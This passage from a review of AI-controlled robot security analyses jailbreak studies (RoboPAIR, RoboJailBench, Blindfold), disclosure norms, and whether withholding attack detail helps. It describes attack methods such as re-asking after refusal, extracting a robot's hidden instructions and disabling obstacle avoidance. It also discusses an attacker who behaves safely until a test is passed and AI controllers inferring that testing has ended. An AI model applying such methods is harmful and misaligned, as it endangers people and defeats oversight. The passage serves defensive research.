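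The assumed 90% sensitivity may be too high for attacks that use ordinary language. In a sample of 20 records of such attacks, Failure-First's grading labeled 45% as benign requests. If a grader caught only 55% of the harmful runs, the same observed rate of 40% would imply a true rate of 38%. Researchers therefore need to check their grader against human judgments on both harmful and harmless runs, separately for each attack family.

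### Combining the results

The way researchers combine their results can change the success rate for an attack family considerably.

Zhang and colleagues divide violations by when they become harmful. Some, such as a collision with a fragile object, count immediately. Others count only after repeated events, or after one action has made the next one dangerous. The averages below come from their results for each group of scenarios.

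| When the violation counts | Scenarios | OpenVLA | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 99 | 95% | 96% |
| After repeated events | 22 | 86% | 95% |
| After an earlier action creates the danger | 14 | 26% | 87% |

The paper's text gives averages of 88.9% and 66.1% across all six models for the last two types, but its results table implies about 94% and 77%.

OpenVLA's 26% attack success rate may reflect a lack of skill rather than safety. Many of these scenarios require the robot to complete a long task, and OpenVLA completed only 53.7% of long tasks even in normal scenes. A robot that fails before it reaches the dangerous step looks safe. OpenVLA-OFT, a more skilled version of the same model, completed 97.1% of normal tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, and attacks on it succeeded more often. Researchers should therefore report a robot's success rate on ordinary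 tasks alongside the attack success rate.

OpenVLA's overall rate of 64.9% weights ten groups equally, although the groups contain between 3 and 35 scenarios. Weighting every scenario equally raises the rate to about 87%. Both methods are valid, but a reader needs the group sizes to interpret either number. Rates for the smallest groups are also unstable. In one group of three scenarios, OpenVLA's rate ranged from 0% to 100% over ten runs.

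Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. On RoboJailBench's driving images, two jailbreaks each worked 1% of the time, while the other two worked 70% and 98% of the time. Yeke and colleagues average the four into a safety score of 57.5%. An attacker who knows which jailbreak works best would use that one, so the 98% matters more to a manufacturer than the average.

### Why a low rate does not limit an adaptive attacker

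Suppose a robot does nothing harmful in 300 test runs. If later runs resemble the test, a standard calculation puts its rate of harmful events below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker can make later runs differ from the test, most simply by using an attack that the testers never tried, perhaps one designed around the robot's guardrail. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyzes an attacker who has access to the robot during the test but leaves it alone until it passes.

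The argument is that testers cannot distinguish this robot from a safe one, because during the test it behaves exactly like a safe one. If safe robots usually pass, so will this robot. The attacker then starts to interfere. Singh proves that the expected number of extra harmful events is at least:

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

$H$ is the number of tasks the robot does without inspection after it passes the test. $v$ is the rate of harmful events under attack, and $p$ is the rate without an attack. $1-\gamma$ is the minimum probability that an unattacked robot passes. For example, with 100 tasks, a harmful event rate of 60% under attack and 1% without, and a 95% chance of passing, the attacker can expect to cause at least 56 extra harmful events.

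A longer test does not lower this number if safe robots still pass just as often and the robot still does 100 uninspected tasks afterward. The test may have measured the rate correctly at the time, but it is a mistake to assume that the rate will stay the same.

The proof assumes that approval is permanent and that nobody inspects later runs. It also assumes that the attacker leaves no trace during the test, knows when the robot has passed, and keeps access afterward. Someone with lasting control over a planner's data feed might fit this description, but a passerby who makes one request does not. Singh also found that an AI controller could often infer from noisy clues that a test had ended, so keeping the result secret may not be enough.

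In one simulation of robots working together, Singh had the attacker wait for approval and then interfere. The robots' planned movements brought them too close together in 34 of the next 36 runs, compared with 9 of 40 calibration runs without an attack. Approval required only three uneventful runs, a very lenient rule that Singh does not propose as a safety standard. The simulation measured planned distance rather than contact, and the experiments did not include VLA models or test for physical damage.

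Inspection after approval can limit the damage. Singh tested a monitor that permanently stops an AI agent when harmful events become too frequent. Violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Part of the reduction came from the agents attempting only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. Per attempted task, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%. The monitor reacts only after harm has occurred, so it cannot prevent a first irreversible event, such as a serious injury.

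## What do published studies release, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who attack robots usually publish inputs that worked and their success rates, and some also publish the attack code. The team that introduced RoboPAIR in 2024 warned the manufacturers, published its method with examples, and explained why it thought publication was justified. Later teams have followed only parts of this approach.

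### The RoboPAIR study

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR as the first algorithm designed to jailbreak robots with LLM planners. It adapts PAIR, a program some of the same researchers published the year before to jailbreak chatbots. One language model keeps rewording a harmful request while others grade the robot's answers for compliance and for whether the robot could run the resulting code. PAIR grades only compliance, and many of its jailbreaks fail on a robot.

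The team tested three systems, one for each level of attacker access:

- **White-box:** Dolphins, an open-source NVIDIA model for self-driving cars.
- **Gray-box:** a Jackal, a ground robot made by Clearpath Robotics, with GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker can read the planner's instructions but cannot change the sensors or bypass the ordinary control software.
- **Black-box:** the Unitree Go2 robot dog, which takes voice commands and passes them to a model that appeared to be GPT-3.5.

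Each system faced seven harmful tasks, with five attempts at each, so every percentage in the table comes from 35 attempts. Two human experts checked the jailbreaks.

| How the team made the request | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 14% | 3% | 8% |
| Again after a refusal, with less context | 100% | 91% | 97% |
| Inside a fixed, hand-written template | 94% | 86% | 89% |
| Through PAIR | 26% | 14% | 49% |
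| Through RoboPAIR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three columns measure different things. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model produced a plan that would be dangerous for a car to follow, but the test didn't involve a car. An attack on the Go2 succeeded only if the robot physically performed the requested action. The Go2 column is therefore the best evidence of physical danger, and Robey and colleagues call the Go2 attack the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use. In a further test, they got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance.

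The black-box label slightly understates how much the team knew about the Go2. The team first got the robot to reveal its hidden instructions, then used them to prepare the attacks. The team could not be sure which model the robot used, so it prepared one set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and another on GPT-4. RoboPAIR succeeded every time with both sets.

A perfect score from 35 attempts has a 95% Wilson interval of about 90% to 100%. This interval is too narrow because the attempts repeat the same seven tasks.

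On the Go2, RoboPAIR succeeded in one more of 35 attempts than the follow-up request did. Robey and colleagues ask whether anyone needs an automated search when such simple methods work. They conclude that robots with LLM planners are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody tries to trick them.

Before publishing, the team sent a draft to leading AI companies and to three manufacturers, NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree, all of which discussed the work with the researchers. The paper contains an outline of the method, examples of successful requests for each system, and a translation of the Go2's hidden instructions. On the six-level scale, it reaches the level of exact inputs. The attack program, RoboPAIR, seems to have become public as well, because Yeke and colleagues describe all the attacks in RoboJailBench, which include it, as coming from publicly available, open-source frameworks.

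The team gave advance notice, but this falls short of full coordinated disclosure. Their disclosure statement mentions no agreed time for repair and no fix.

### Why the RoboPAIR team published

Robey and colleagues accept that their findings could enable physical harm. They add that this concern may be stronger for robots than for chatbots, because companies already use such robots in safety-critical work. They give three reasons for publishing anyway.

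One is that the technology does not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk. The three systems could not carry out harmful actions without targeted prompting and a suitable setting, and attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access.

But a robot dog can cause harm that is not "catastrophic", such as knocking a person down, and the same paper describes Go2 robots in police work and in war zones, some of them fitted with weapons. The need for physical access also offers less protection than it did. In 2025 Huang, Li and colleagues reported flaws in the Go2's radio links and cloud service, although an attacker who can send forged movement commands does not need a jailbreak.

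Robey and colleagues also want to give an early warning. Companies are working toward fully autonomous robot assistants, so the team argues that researchers should understand the weaknesses now and propose defenses before the attacks can do real harm. The team is betting that defenses will improve faster than the danger grows, and it cannot withdraw the details if it is wrong. Two years later, in RoboJailBench, RoboPAIR still often got a Google robot model to agree to harmful requests.

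The remaining reason is that strong attacks have often led to stronger defenses in machine-learning security. Robey and colleagues point to image recognition and to chatbots, where developers train models on jailbreaks from public collections and from bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. PAIR, a published attack on chatbots, supports their case because testers use it on models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But it also shows the risk of openness, because about a year later it became an attack on robots with only a few additions.

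Another part of the paper weakens this argument. The team hopes its data will help developers fine-tune models (train them further) and build filters. But the team also warns that filters may fail on robots because the danger depends on the surroundings, and that fine-tuning may not suit robot companies, most of which use another company's model over the internet. The team recommends a physical safety filter that limits what the robot can do and takes its surroundings into account.

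The same five researchers later published RoboGuard, the guardrail that made RoboPAIR less effective in RoboJailBench. This fits the claim that attacks lead to defenses, but it is weak evidence about whether the researchers needed to publish the exact inputs, because they already had those inputs themselves.

Only one of the three reasons, that past attacks have led to defenses, supports releasing operational detail specifically. Low risk reduces the harm from publication without making it useful. An early warning could omit that detail and consist of only the attack family, its cause and its success rate.

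### What later teams released

In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a consumer robot made by Pollen Robotics. They found that someone on the same network could replace the robot's instructions to its language model without a password. For contrast, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) attacked three commercial chatbots in *ADVERSA* and withheld the prompts that worked.

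The table covers what each team's release and ethics statements mention.

| Study | Public | On request | Withheld | Told before publication | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues (RoboPAIR) | Pattern-level findings, scenarios, sample exact inputs and an outline of the attack program | None mentioned | None mentioned | The three manufacturers and leading AI companies | No catastrophic risk yet, early warning, and a record of attacks leading to defenses |
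| Yeke and colleagues (RoboJailBench) | Pattern-level findings, scenarios, exact inputs and attack-generating code | None mentioned | None mentioned | Nobody mentioned | The attack methods were already public, and the prompts can help developers strengthen robots |
| Akingbola and colleagues (social robots) | Pattern-level findings, exact inputs, a proof of concept in code, test logs and a reproduction guide | None mentioned | None mentioned | Pollen Robotics | Others can reproduce the results |
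| Owiredu-Ashley (ADVERSA) | Pattern-level findings, three of the five harmful objectives, an attack-generating model, code and conversation logs | Full materials for replication, and summaries of the other two objectives | Successful prompts and two objectives | Nobody | Exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research, and the weaknesses were already known |

Blindfold, by Huang, Yang and colleagues, also releases more detail than is typical. It lists the 20 harmful tasks from its robot-arm trial and prints worked examples of the harmless-looking actions that lead to harm.

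The attack methods were already public, as Yeke and colleagues say, but the jailbreak prompts they release are partly new because they applied those methods to their own pairs of requests. Someone who already had the attack programs could have produced similar prompts, so the release mainly saves that person time and computation, and it saves defenders the same effort.

The RoboJailBench ethics statement also says that no physical robot did anything harmful and that the data collection put nobody at risk. This shows that the experiment was safe, but not that the release is safe. The toy and the water in the Blindfold trial similarly protected people in the laboratory, but they do not limit what a reader might do with the published examples. An ethics statement can therefore cover the experiment thoroughly without examining the release.

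Akingbola and colleagues released the most complete package for attacking a specific product. They also released code for two of their recommended repairs, a login check and a filter for requests from untrusted websites. Other developers who made the same mistake can copy this code.

Even this package does not let other researchers repeat the test exactly, because the public history of Pollen Robotics' code has changed since then and no longer includes the version the team tested. Akingbola and colleagues acknowledge that their materials reproduce the flaw's behavior but do not include an exact copy of the original software.

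Their release also affects people other than Pollen Robotics. To see how common the flaw is, the team examined 59 public code repositories and found 12 that contained genuine robot applications. Of the 11 it could check, 10 had the same kind of unprotected control. The team published its classification of all 59, so a reader could presumably identify the vulnerable projects. It reports privately notifying Pollen Robotics but doesn't mention notifying the developers of the other projects. Those are hobby and student projects, so the number of robots at risk may be small.

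In ADVERSA, Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact prompts but releases a model trained to write new ones. This reverses the usual practice, since the model is likely to stay useful for longer than the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley trained the model because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests, so releasing it also removes that obstacle for other attackers.

The released model is a fairly weak attacker. It jailbroke the chatbots in 4 of 15 conversations, and in longer trial runs it tended to drift from its goal and start thanking its target. Releasing a tool of that quality may still be reasonable, but withholding the author's prompts gives little protection if the model can write similar ones.

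The ADVERSA paper also does not make entirely clear what is public. It says its logs record every prompt from the attacking model, and it promises to release the logs but withhold the prompts. Both are possible if the prompts have been removed from the public copy. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the two hidden objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not explain how researchers are verified.

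### Who heard about the attacks first

Two of the four teams in the table told a manufacturer before publishing. Akingbola and colleagues sent Pollen Robotics a private security advisory before submitting their paper. They do not report a reply or a fix, and they note that the file where they found the flaw is still in the current software.

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any vendor, reasoning that the attacks disguised requests in familiar ways and revealed no new technical vulnerability. Robey and colleagues could have made a similar argument, because jailbreaks were already well known in 2024, but they contacted the manufacturers anyway. A vendor may want to know that a familiar attack still works on its current model. In ADVERSA, two of the five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 ended in full compliance at the first attempt. One conversation per objective is too few to measure how often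 the attack works, but the result would be enough to prompt a vendor to investigate.

The ethics statement for RoboJailBench does not mention notifying Google, whose robot model was the main target. The team may have done so anyway, but readers can't tell, which is one reason to report the notification in the paper.

### Ethics statements in 80 security papers

Papers on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the neighboring field that produced chatbots, commonly fail to mention a vendor. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on three kinds of attack: inputs that mislead a model, backdoors, and the recovery of private data. Some of the papers propose defenses instead of attacks, and none of the findings concern robots.

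| What the reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 of 80 papers (51%) |
| Possible misuse of the work mentioned | 37% |
| Coordinated disclosure reported | 0 of 80 papers |
| No usable code released | 36% |

To check whether researchers had disclosed vulnerabilities to vendors, Lent and colleagues read the sections where papers normally report this, including footnotes, and then searched the papers for words such as "contact" and "company". They could count only disclosures that the papers mentioned, so some teams may have warned a vendor without being counted.

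The choice of models partly explains why none of the papers reported disclosing vulnerabilities to vendors. Many tested older models, such as BERT, or models that the researchers had trained themselves, and self-trained models have no outside vendor to warn. But Lent and colleagues point out that Google still offers an official version of BERT, and that papers on newer commercial models did not report disclosure either.

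The 36% includes papers with no code, a broken link or an empty repository, so it does not measure pattern-level reporting. Some of those researchers may have withheld code to prevent misuse, while others may never have uploaded it. A paper without code can also print the exact inputs of an attack. Withholding counts as a deliberate choice only if the researchers explain it, and Lent and colleagues ask those who decide against releasing code to do so.

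In the reviewed papers, some researchers who propose defenses say that nobody could misuse their work, while another team warns that attackers could study its defense to get around it. This disagreement makes a shared release policy difficult, because researchers who see no risk have no reason to hold anything back.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication and say so in the paper. Neither the RoboPAIR team nor the social-robot team says how much notice it gave. Lent and colleagues cite a good example from outside their sample, a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues on stealing part of a commercial language model. That team reported the flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

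### Is pattern-only reporting the norm?

Failure-First is the only project considered so far with a stated policy of pattern-only reporting. All four robot studies, including Blindfold, made at least some exact inputs public. ADVERSA withheld its successful prompts but released the means of generating more.

Five studies are too few to show how the whole field behaves, especially since nobody chose them at random. Published papers are also a biased source, because they leave out attacks that companies find on their own robots and keep secret, as well as findings that researchers decide are too dangerous to publish. Researchers who do publish have a reason to release their materials, since this lets others check the results. Akingbola and colleagues give reproducibility as the purpose of their whole package.

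Researchers can protect the public by telling the manufacturer before they publish or by leaving out what an attacker would need. Robey et al. and Akingbola et al. told the manufacturer first, and Owiredu-Ashley withheld attack details. None of the four teams in the release table reports doing both. Advance notice works best when the manufacturer repairs the robot before the details appear, but neither team that gave notice describes a repair.

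## Does withholding detail keep an attack out of reach?

Withholding operational detail protects people only if it makes an attacker spend more time or money, or lowers the attacker's chance of success. It makes no difference to an attacker who would have failed anyway, or to one who can get the same result without the missing detail. An attacker can do that by rebuilding the attack from the published description, by finding it independently, or by using a simpler attack that works as well.

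Any one of these routes is enough, so the protection depends on the best of them. Withholding lowers an attacker's chance of success by:

$$p_{\text{full detail}}-\max(p_{\text{rebuild}},\ p_{\text{find}},\ p_{\text{simpler}})$$

Each $p$ is the attacker's chance of success by that route, given their time, money and skill. If another route works at least as well as the published attack, withholding detail does not reduce the attacker's chance of success.

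In the sock example, the right bulb setting sent 62 of 100 white socks to the wrong drawer. Suppose a prankster who knows only the pattern spends an evening trying bulbs and gets 55 socks into the wrong drawer. Withholding the setting has then delayed the prankster by an evening and reduced the number of missorted socks by seven. It doesn't hinder a prankster who can reach the drawers and move the socks by hand.

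### Rebuilding the attack from a paper

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns papers about chatbot jailbreaks into working programs. It uses AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One agent reads the paper and writes a specification, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the specification and returns it for corrections. The system then runs the attack and compares its success rate with the published one. If the rate is more than 10 percentage points lower, another agent looks for the mistake.

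The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, without anyone writing code by hand. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the differences because results above and below the published rates cancel out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it.

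The agents had both the paper and the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and only the paper for the other eight. The averages below come from the results for each attack.

| What the agents had | Attacks | Published success rate | Rebuilt success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 22 | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Paper only | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% |

The two groups contain different attacks, so the table can't show how much the code helped. For a fairer comparison, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added about 5 points for two of the attacks and 49 points for another, which depends on a lot of supporting software. The average gain of 20 points may overstate the usual value of code, because the team picked some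 of the five for their unusually large gains.

For chatbot jailbreaks, publishing a full paper but keeping the code private makes the attack somewhat less reliable and delays an attacker by perhaps half an hour. This gives little protection against most of these attacks, but substantial protection against the most elaborate ones.

*Jailbreak Foundry* does not test pattern-only reporting. Its agents read whole papers and copied any prompt templates word for word, so they often had exact inputs. From a pattern-only report, they would have had to invent the wording. The attacks also targeted only chatbots.

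The agents could tell from the published success rate when a rebuilt attack was falling short. Six attacks went through the extra repair step, five improved, and the average shortfall dropped from 16.2 points to 7.6. This part of the result applies to pattern-level findings, which normally include a success rate. An attacker could use that rate in the same way, although it would help much less without the original wording.

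### Rebuilding the attack from a patch

For conventional software flaws, a patch can reveal as much as a paper, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the repair. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested whether Anthropic's models could build exploits from patches without the original exploit code. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first in just under an hour. It also succeeded with 8 of 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 per exploit.

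Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the Firefox test used one component of the browser in isolation. The publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards switched off. The best of them built two of the Firefox exploits, and none built a Windows exploit.

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the flaw is officially disclosed. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 flaws with a public fix on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the fix came before the disclosure, by a median of 18 days. During that time, a capable attacker can work out the exploit from the fix, even if researchers withhold their code.

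This applies to a robot's phone app, radio software and cloud service, but much less to a jailbreak. Retraining a model changes a huge number of internal values at once, and comparing the old values with the new ones probably would not point to a single weakness. Many companies also run their models on their own servers, where an attacker can't compare versions.

### Finding the attack independently

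In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI security tool to examine three consumer robots. The tool had access to each robot but started with no information beyond the product's name. It helped the team find 38 flaws: 9 in a lawnmower, 12 in a powered exoskeleton and 17 in a window cleaner. People guided the tool throughout and intervened when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

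The tool took about 7 hours in total to complete the assessments, and the team estimates that experts would have needed 33. Neither figure is a controlled measurement, and several team members work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool. An outside, human-led team also examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. At that pace, three robots would take about 15 hours, so the tool may have been only twice as fast as people. But even 5 hours of skilled work is a low barrier for someone who wants to attack a robot.

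Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they are withholding exploitation details until patches exist, although their paper contains some operational detail. Withholding all of it might not have achieved much, because many of the flaws were of an obvious kind that an attacker would look for without reading any paper, such as a missing check on who is sending commands. A co-author of the study writes in IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) that he and a colleague found the same classes of flaw in a 2017 assessment of more than a dozen robots. His account is not independent confirmation, but the Go2 study by Huang, Li and colleagues also found weak authentication.

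Software developers have begun to see many people find the same flaw at once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. According to the security documentation for the Linux operating system, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find the same bugs when they use AI, "often on the same day". Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, considers bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

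The people in these examples reported what they found. The examples make it more plausible that attackers find the same flaws, but they do not show how often. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence that attackers do so less often than the examples suggest. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American organizations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms without access, but he found no evidence that attackers had been using the additional flaws. Many flaws that a strong AI model can find may therefore be unknown to attackers, at least until attackers have equally strong models.

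### Using a simpler attack

An attacker doesn't need a withheld method if a cruder one works as well. Asking again after a refusal worked almost as often as RoboPAIR on the robots Robey and colleagues tested, and rewording the request worked more often than RoboPAIR in RoboJailBench. Keeping the RoboPAIR program private would have made little difference to someone who wanted one of these robots to misbehave.

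Which method works best also depends on the model. When Fang and colleagues ran their rebuilt attacks on GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many versions of a request and keep the best one succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 27% for attacks that adapt to the model's replies. On GPT-4, the adaptive attacks did better, by 72% to 45%. An attacker without the more sophisticated adaptive program would therefore have done worse against GPT-4 but possibly better against GPT-5.1.

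Sometimes the simplest way to cause the same harm doesn't involve AI. A person close enough to make a robot arm knock over a vase by speaking to it could knock the vase over by hand. The robot matters more if the attacker is far away, wants to affect many homes at once, or wants someone else to take the blame.

Another attack can substitute for a withheld one only if the same attacker can use it and it causes the same harm. A passerby who can only talk to the robot can't send it forged commands, and a jailbreak that gets a robot to agree in words may not get it to move. Manufacturers can also block the simple attacks. If they do, an elaborate attack that still works becomes more useful to attackers, and withholding its details becomes more important.

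### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

Studies of conventional software offer the best evidence on the effects of publishing a working attack. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* uses data from nearly 500 organizations, gathered with Kenna Security. When exploit code became public before a patch, attackers started using the flaw an average of 98 days earlier. Flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organizations. Publishing the code early did not lead organizations to repair their systems sooner.

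The size of this effect is uncertain. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* describes an earlier analysis by the same partners, which covered 473 exploited flaws and put the attackers' advantage at 47 days. Both analyses are also observational, and a flaw in a popular product attracts both researchers who write exploit code and criminals who would have attacked it anyway. Some of the additional activity might therefore have occurred without the code.

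Most published exploit code does not seem to lead to attacks. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports, from the same research, that 6.5% of flaws have public exploit code, while 1.3% have public code and are known to have been exploited. About one in five flaws with public code is thus known to have been exploited.

Records of when attacks began are often poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded date of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalog of exploited flaws listed the flaw. They also found that one of their data collectors had been recording the publication of exploit code as an attack, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. This mistake would make code and attacks appear to arrive together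 even if they were unrelated. Cyentia Institute may not have had this problem, but a figure as exact as 98 days deserves some caution.

Mosk found a weaker connection between public exploit code and attacks. As the Glasswing organizations disclosed more flaws, the number with such code rose by about two thirds, but the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. He can rule out a doubling in that second number, but it is too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws.

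Both sets of results can be right, because Mosk counts how many flaws attackers used, while Cyentia Institute measures how heavily they used each one. Public code could lead many attackers to the same flaw without increasing the number of flaws they use.

Withholding exploit code may also work only for a while, because somebody else can write it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looks at serious flaws that attackers have used and for which exploit code is public. The code appeared a median of 12 days after the flaw's disclosure. The sample excludes flaws without public code, so it does not show how often an exploit stays private.

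### How far the software evidence applies to robots

The software evidence applies best to a robot's conventional flaws. A shared password or an unprotected cloud service works the same way in a robot as in any other connected device, and one exploit can reach many machines. For example, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a way to reach 267 other lawnmowers from one.

It is a weaker guide to attacks on the AI model, for several reasons:

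- A software exploit usually works on every computer that runs the vulnerable version. A jailbreak may work on one model and not on another. One of the attacks rebuilt by Fang and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time on one model and 0% on another.
- The 98-day figure compares code that came out before a patch with code that came out after it. Some weaknesses in AI models have no patch, so there is no comparable date.
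- Criminals already make money from attacks on ordinary computers. Fewer people may have a reason to attack a household robot, in which case a 15-fold increase would start from a much lower level.

### What withholding can still cost an attacker

Withholding detail is still useful for the less obvious families of attack, because other people are less likely to discover them independently. Many people would think of asking a robot twice, but few would work out how to alter an image so that a particular VLA model stops moving. Even after reading a pattern-level finding, an attacker would need the model or a close substitute, the skill to calculate the image and a way to test it.

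Tuned settings also make an attack more reliable. In the RedVLA tests, the added objects caused violations less often before the team adjusted the scene. An attacker could rediscover the settings by rehearsing, but without rehearsal would succeed at a rate closer to that lower one.

Reliability matters more for attacks on robots than on chatbots because failed attempts are riskier. An attacker can try a chatbot hundreds of times in private, but may get only one attempt on a robot in a shopping mall before a guard notices. If the five-attack comparison by Fang and colleagues carried over to robots, withholding the code would raise the chance of failure on the first attempt from about 14% to 34%. That might deter an attacker in a mall, but it would hardly matter to someone at home who has time to keep trying.

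Withholding detail is more effective when an attack requires physical access to a robot, but the price of a robot limits this added protection, because an attacker can buy the same model, practice in private, and then use the result elsewhere. That is affordable for a robot dog sold to hobbyists and much less so for an industrial arm in a custom-built factory cell. Renting or borrowing a robot would cost less.

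A delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Three extra weeks could protect every owner if the manufacturer sends out a repair in two, but they only postpone the harm if no repair is coming.

### What withholding is worth for each family

The table uses this evidence to rate the attack families. The ratings are judgments and assume that the researcher publishes the pattern but keeps the operational detail private.

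| Family | Easiest way around withholding | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions in dangerous surroundings | The pattern is already the attack, so the attacker makes up an example. | Almost none, except for a tested list of reliable phrasings |
| Jailbreaks | The attacker rewords the request or asks again. | Low for most, higher for elaborate attacks on well-defended models |
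| Instructions hidden in the environment | The attacker writes a sign and tries it. | Low if the attacker can rehearse, moderate otherwise |
| Misleading objects | The attacker moves everyday things around until one arrangement works. | Moderate, mainly through lower reliability |
| Misleading images calculated for one model | The attacker gets hold of the model or a similar one and repeats the calculation. | High while the model is private, lower if it is open |
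| Backdoors planted in training | The attacker guesses or steals the trigger, or plants a new backdoor. | High for the trigger of a model already in use, lower for the general method |
| Compromise spreading between robots | The attacker takes over one robot by another method and experiments with its messages. | Uncertain, because most of the research is in simulation |
| Obvious conventional flaws | The attacker examines the robot, perhaps with an AI tool. | Hours to weeks |
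| Unusual conventional flaws | The attacker waits for the patch and works backward from it. | Potentially high until the patch comes out, then low |

A finding can belong in two rows. If a robot obeys a hidden instruction on a sign only when the sign has a particular layout, the attack family is easy to exploit in principle, but that layout may have taken weeks to find. Publishing the family would reveal little, and keeping the layout private could still give the manufacturer some time to fix the flaw.

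## What can defenders build from a pattern, and when do they need the attack itself?

Defenders can often design a safeguard from a pattern alone. To learn how well it works, they usually need to test it against real attacks, including ones adapted to the safeguard.

### From a pattern to a defense

Suppose engineers at a household robot company read that attackers can hide a harmful task in a series of ordinary-looking actions, which is the pattern behind Blindfold. They don't have Blindfold's inputs, so they invent their own test case, in which a prankster asks the robot to put the plug in the kitchen sink, turn on the tap and go back to its charger. An owner might reasonably ask for any one of these actions, but together they flood the kitchen.

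The engineers can turn the pattern into a defense in five steps:

1. Name the broken assumption. The robot's filter checks one action at a time, so it relies on the assumption that a plan is safe if every action in it is safe.
2. Choose where to check. A robot with an LLM planner has a plan before it moves, so the engineers put the check there. With a VLA model, they might have to predict the results of its movements instead.
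3. Write a testable requirement. "The robot must not cause a flood" is too vague for a program to check. "No plan may leave a tap running over a plugged sink after the robot has left the room" is specific enough. The engineers also require the robot to fill the sink for the dishes when asked, because a robot that refused to touch taps would otherwise pass.
4. Build private test cases. The engineers write similar plans for baths and paddling pools, and pair each with a harmless plan in which the robot turns off the tap. They hide some of the cases from the people who tune the check, so that nobody can tune it to those cases.
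5. Retest after each change to the model, the rules, the sensors or the robot's software. An update elsewhere in the robot can undo the defense even if nobody has touched the check.

The new check has to predict how each action will change the kitchen, and then judge the outcome of the whole plan.

| Action | Judged alone | Predicted state afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plug in the sink | Acceptable | The sink is plugged and the tap is off. |
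| Turn on the tap | Acceptable | The sink is filling and the robot is beside it. |
| Return to the charger | Acceptable | The sink is filling and the robot has gone, so the check rejects the plan. |

The check should look for unacceptable states throughout the plan, because checking only the end state is not always enough. For example, a plan to flood the floor and then mop it ends with a clean kitchen.

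Several research teams have built tests that separate actions from plans. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated households, separately tests whether a model can judge an action in its context and whether it can carry out a whole task safely. *SENTINEL* (2025) checks sampled records of a robot's behavior against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "turn off the tap before leaving".

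*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) is a useful model for the third step. It adds a logic-based verifier to a planner, and none of the final plans in its tests contained a hazardous action. It also measures how many tasks the robot completes, how often it wrongly rejects a safe task and how many seconds each check takes. A requirement that covered only hazards would leave out these trade-offs.

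### How RoboGuard checks a whole plan

RoboGuard, the guardrail from the team behind RoboPAIR, applies the same idea to robots with LLM planners. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and a few general rules. The team used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
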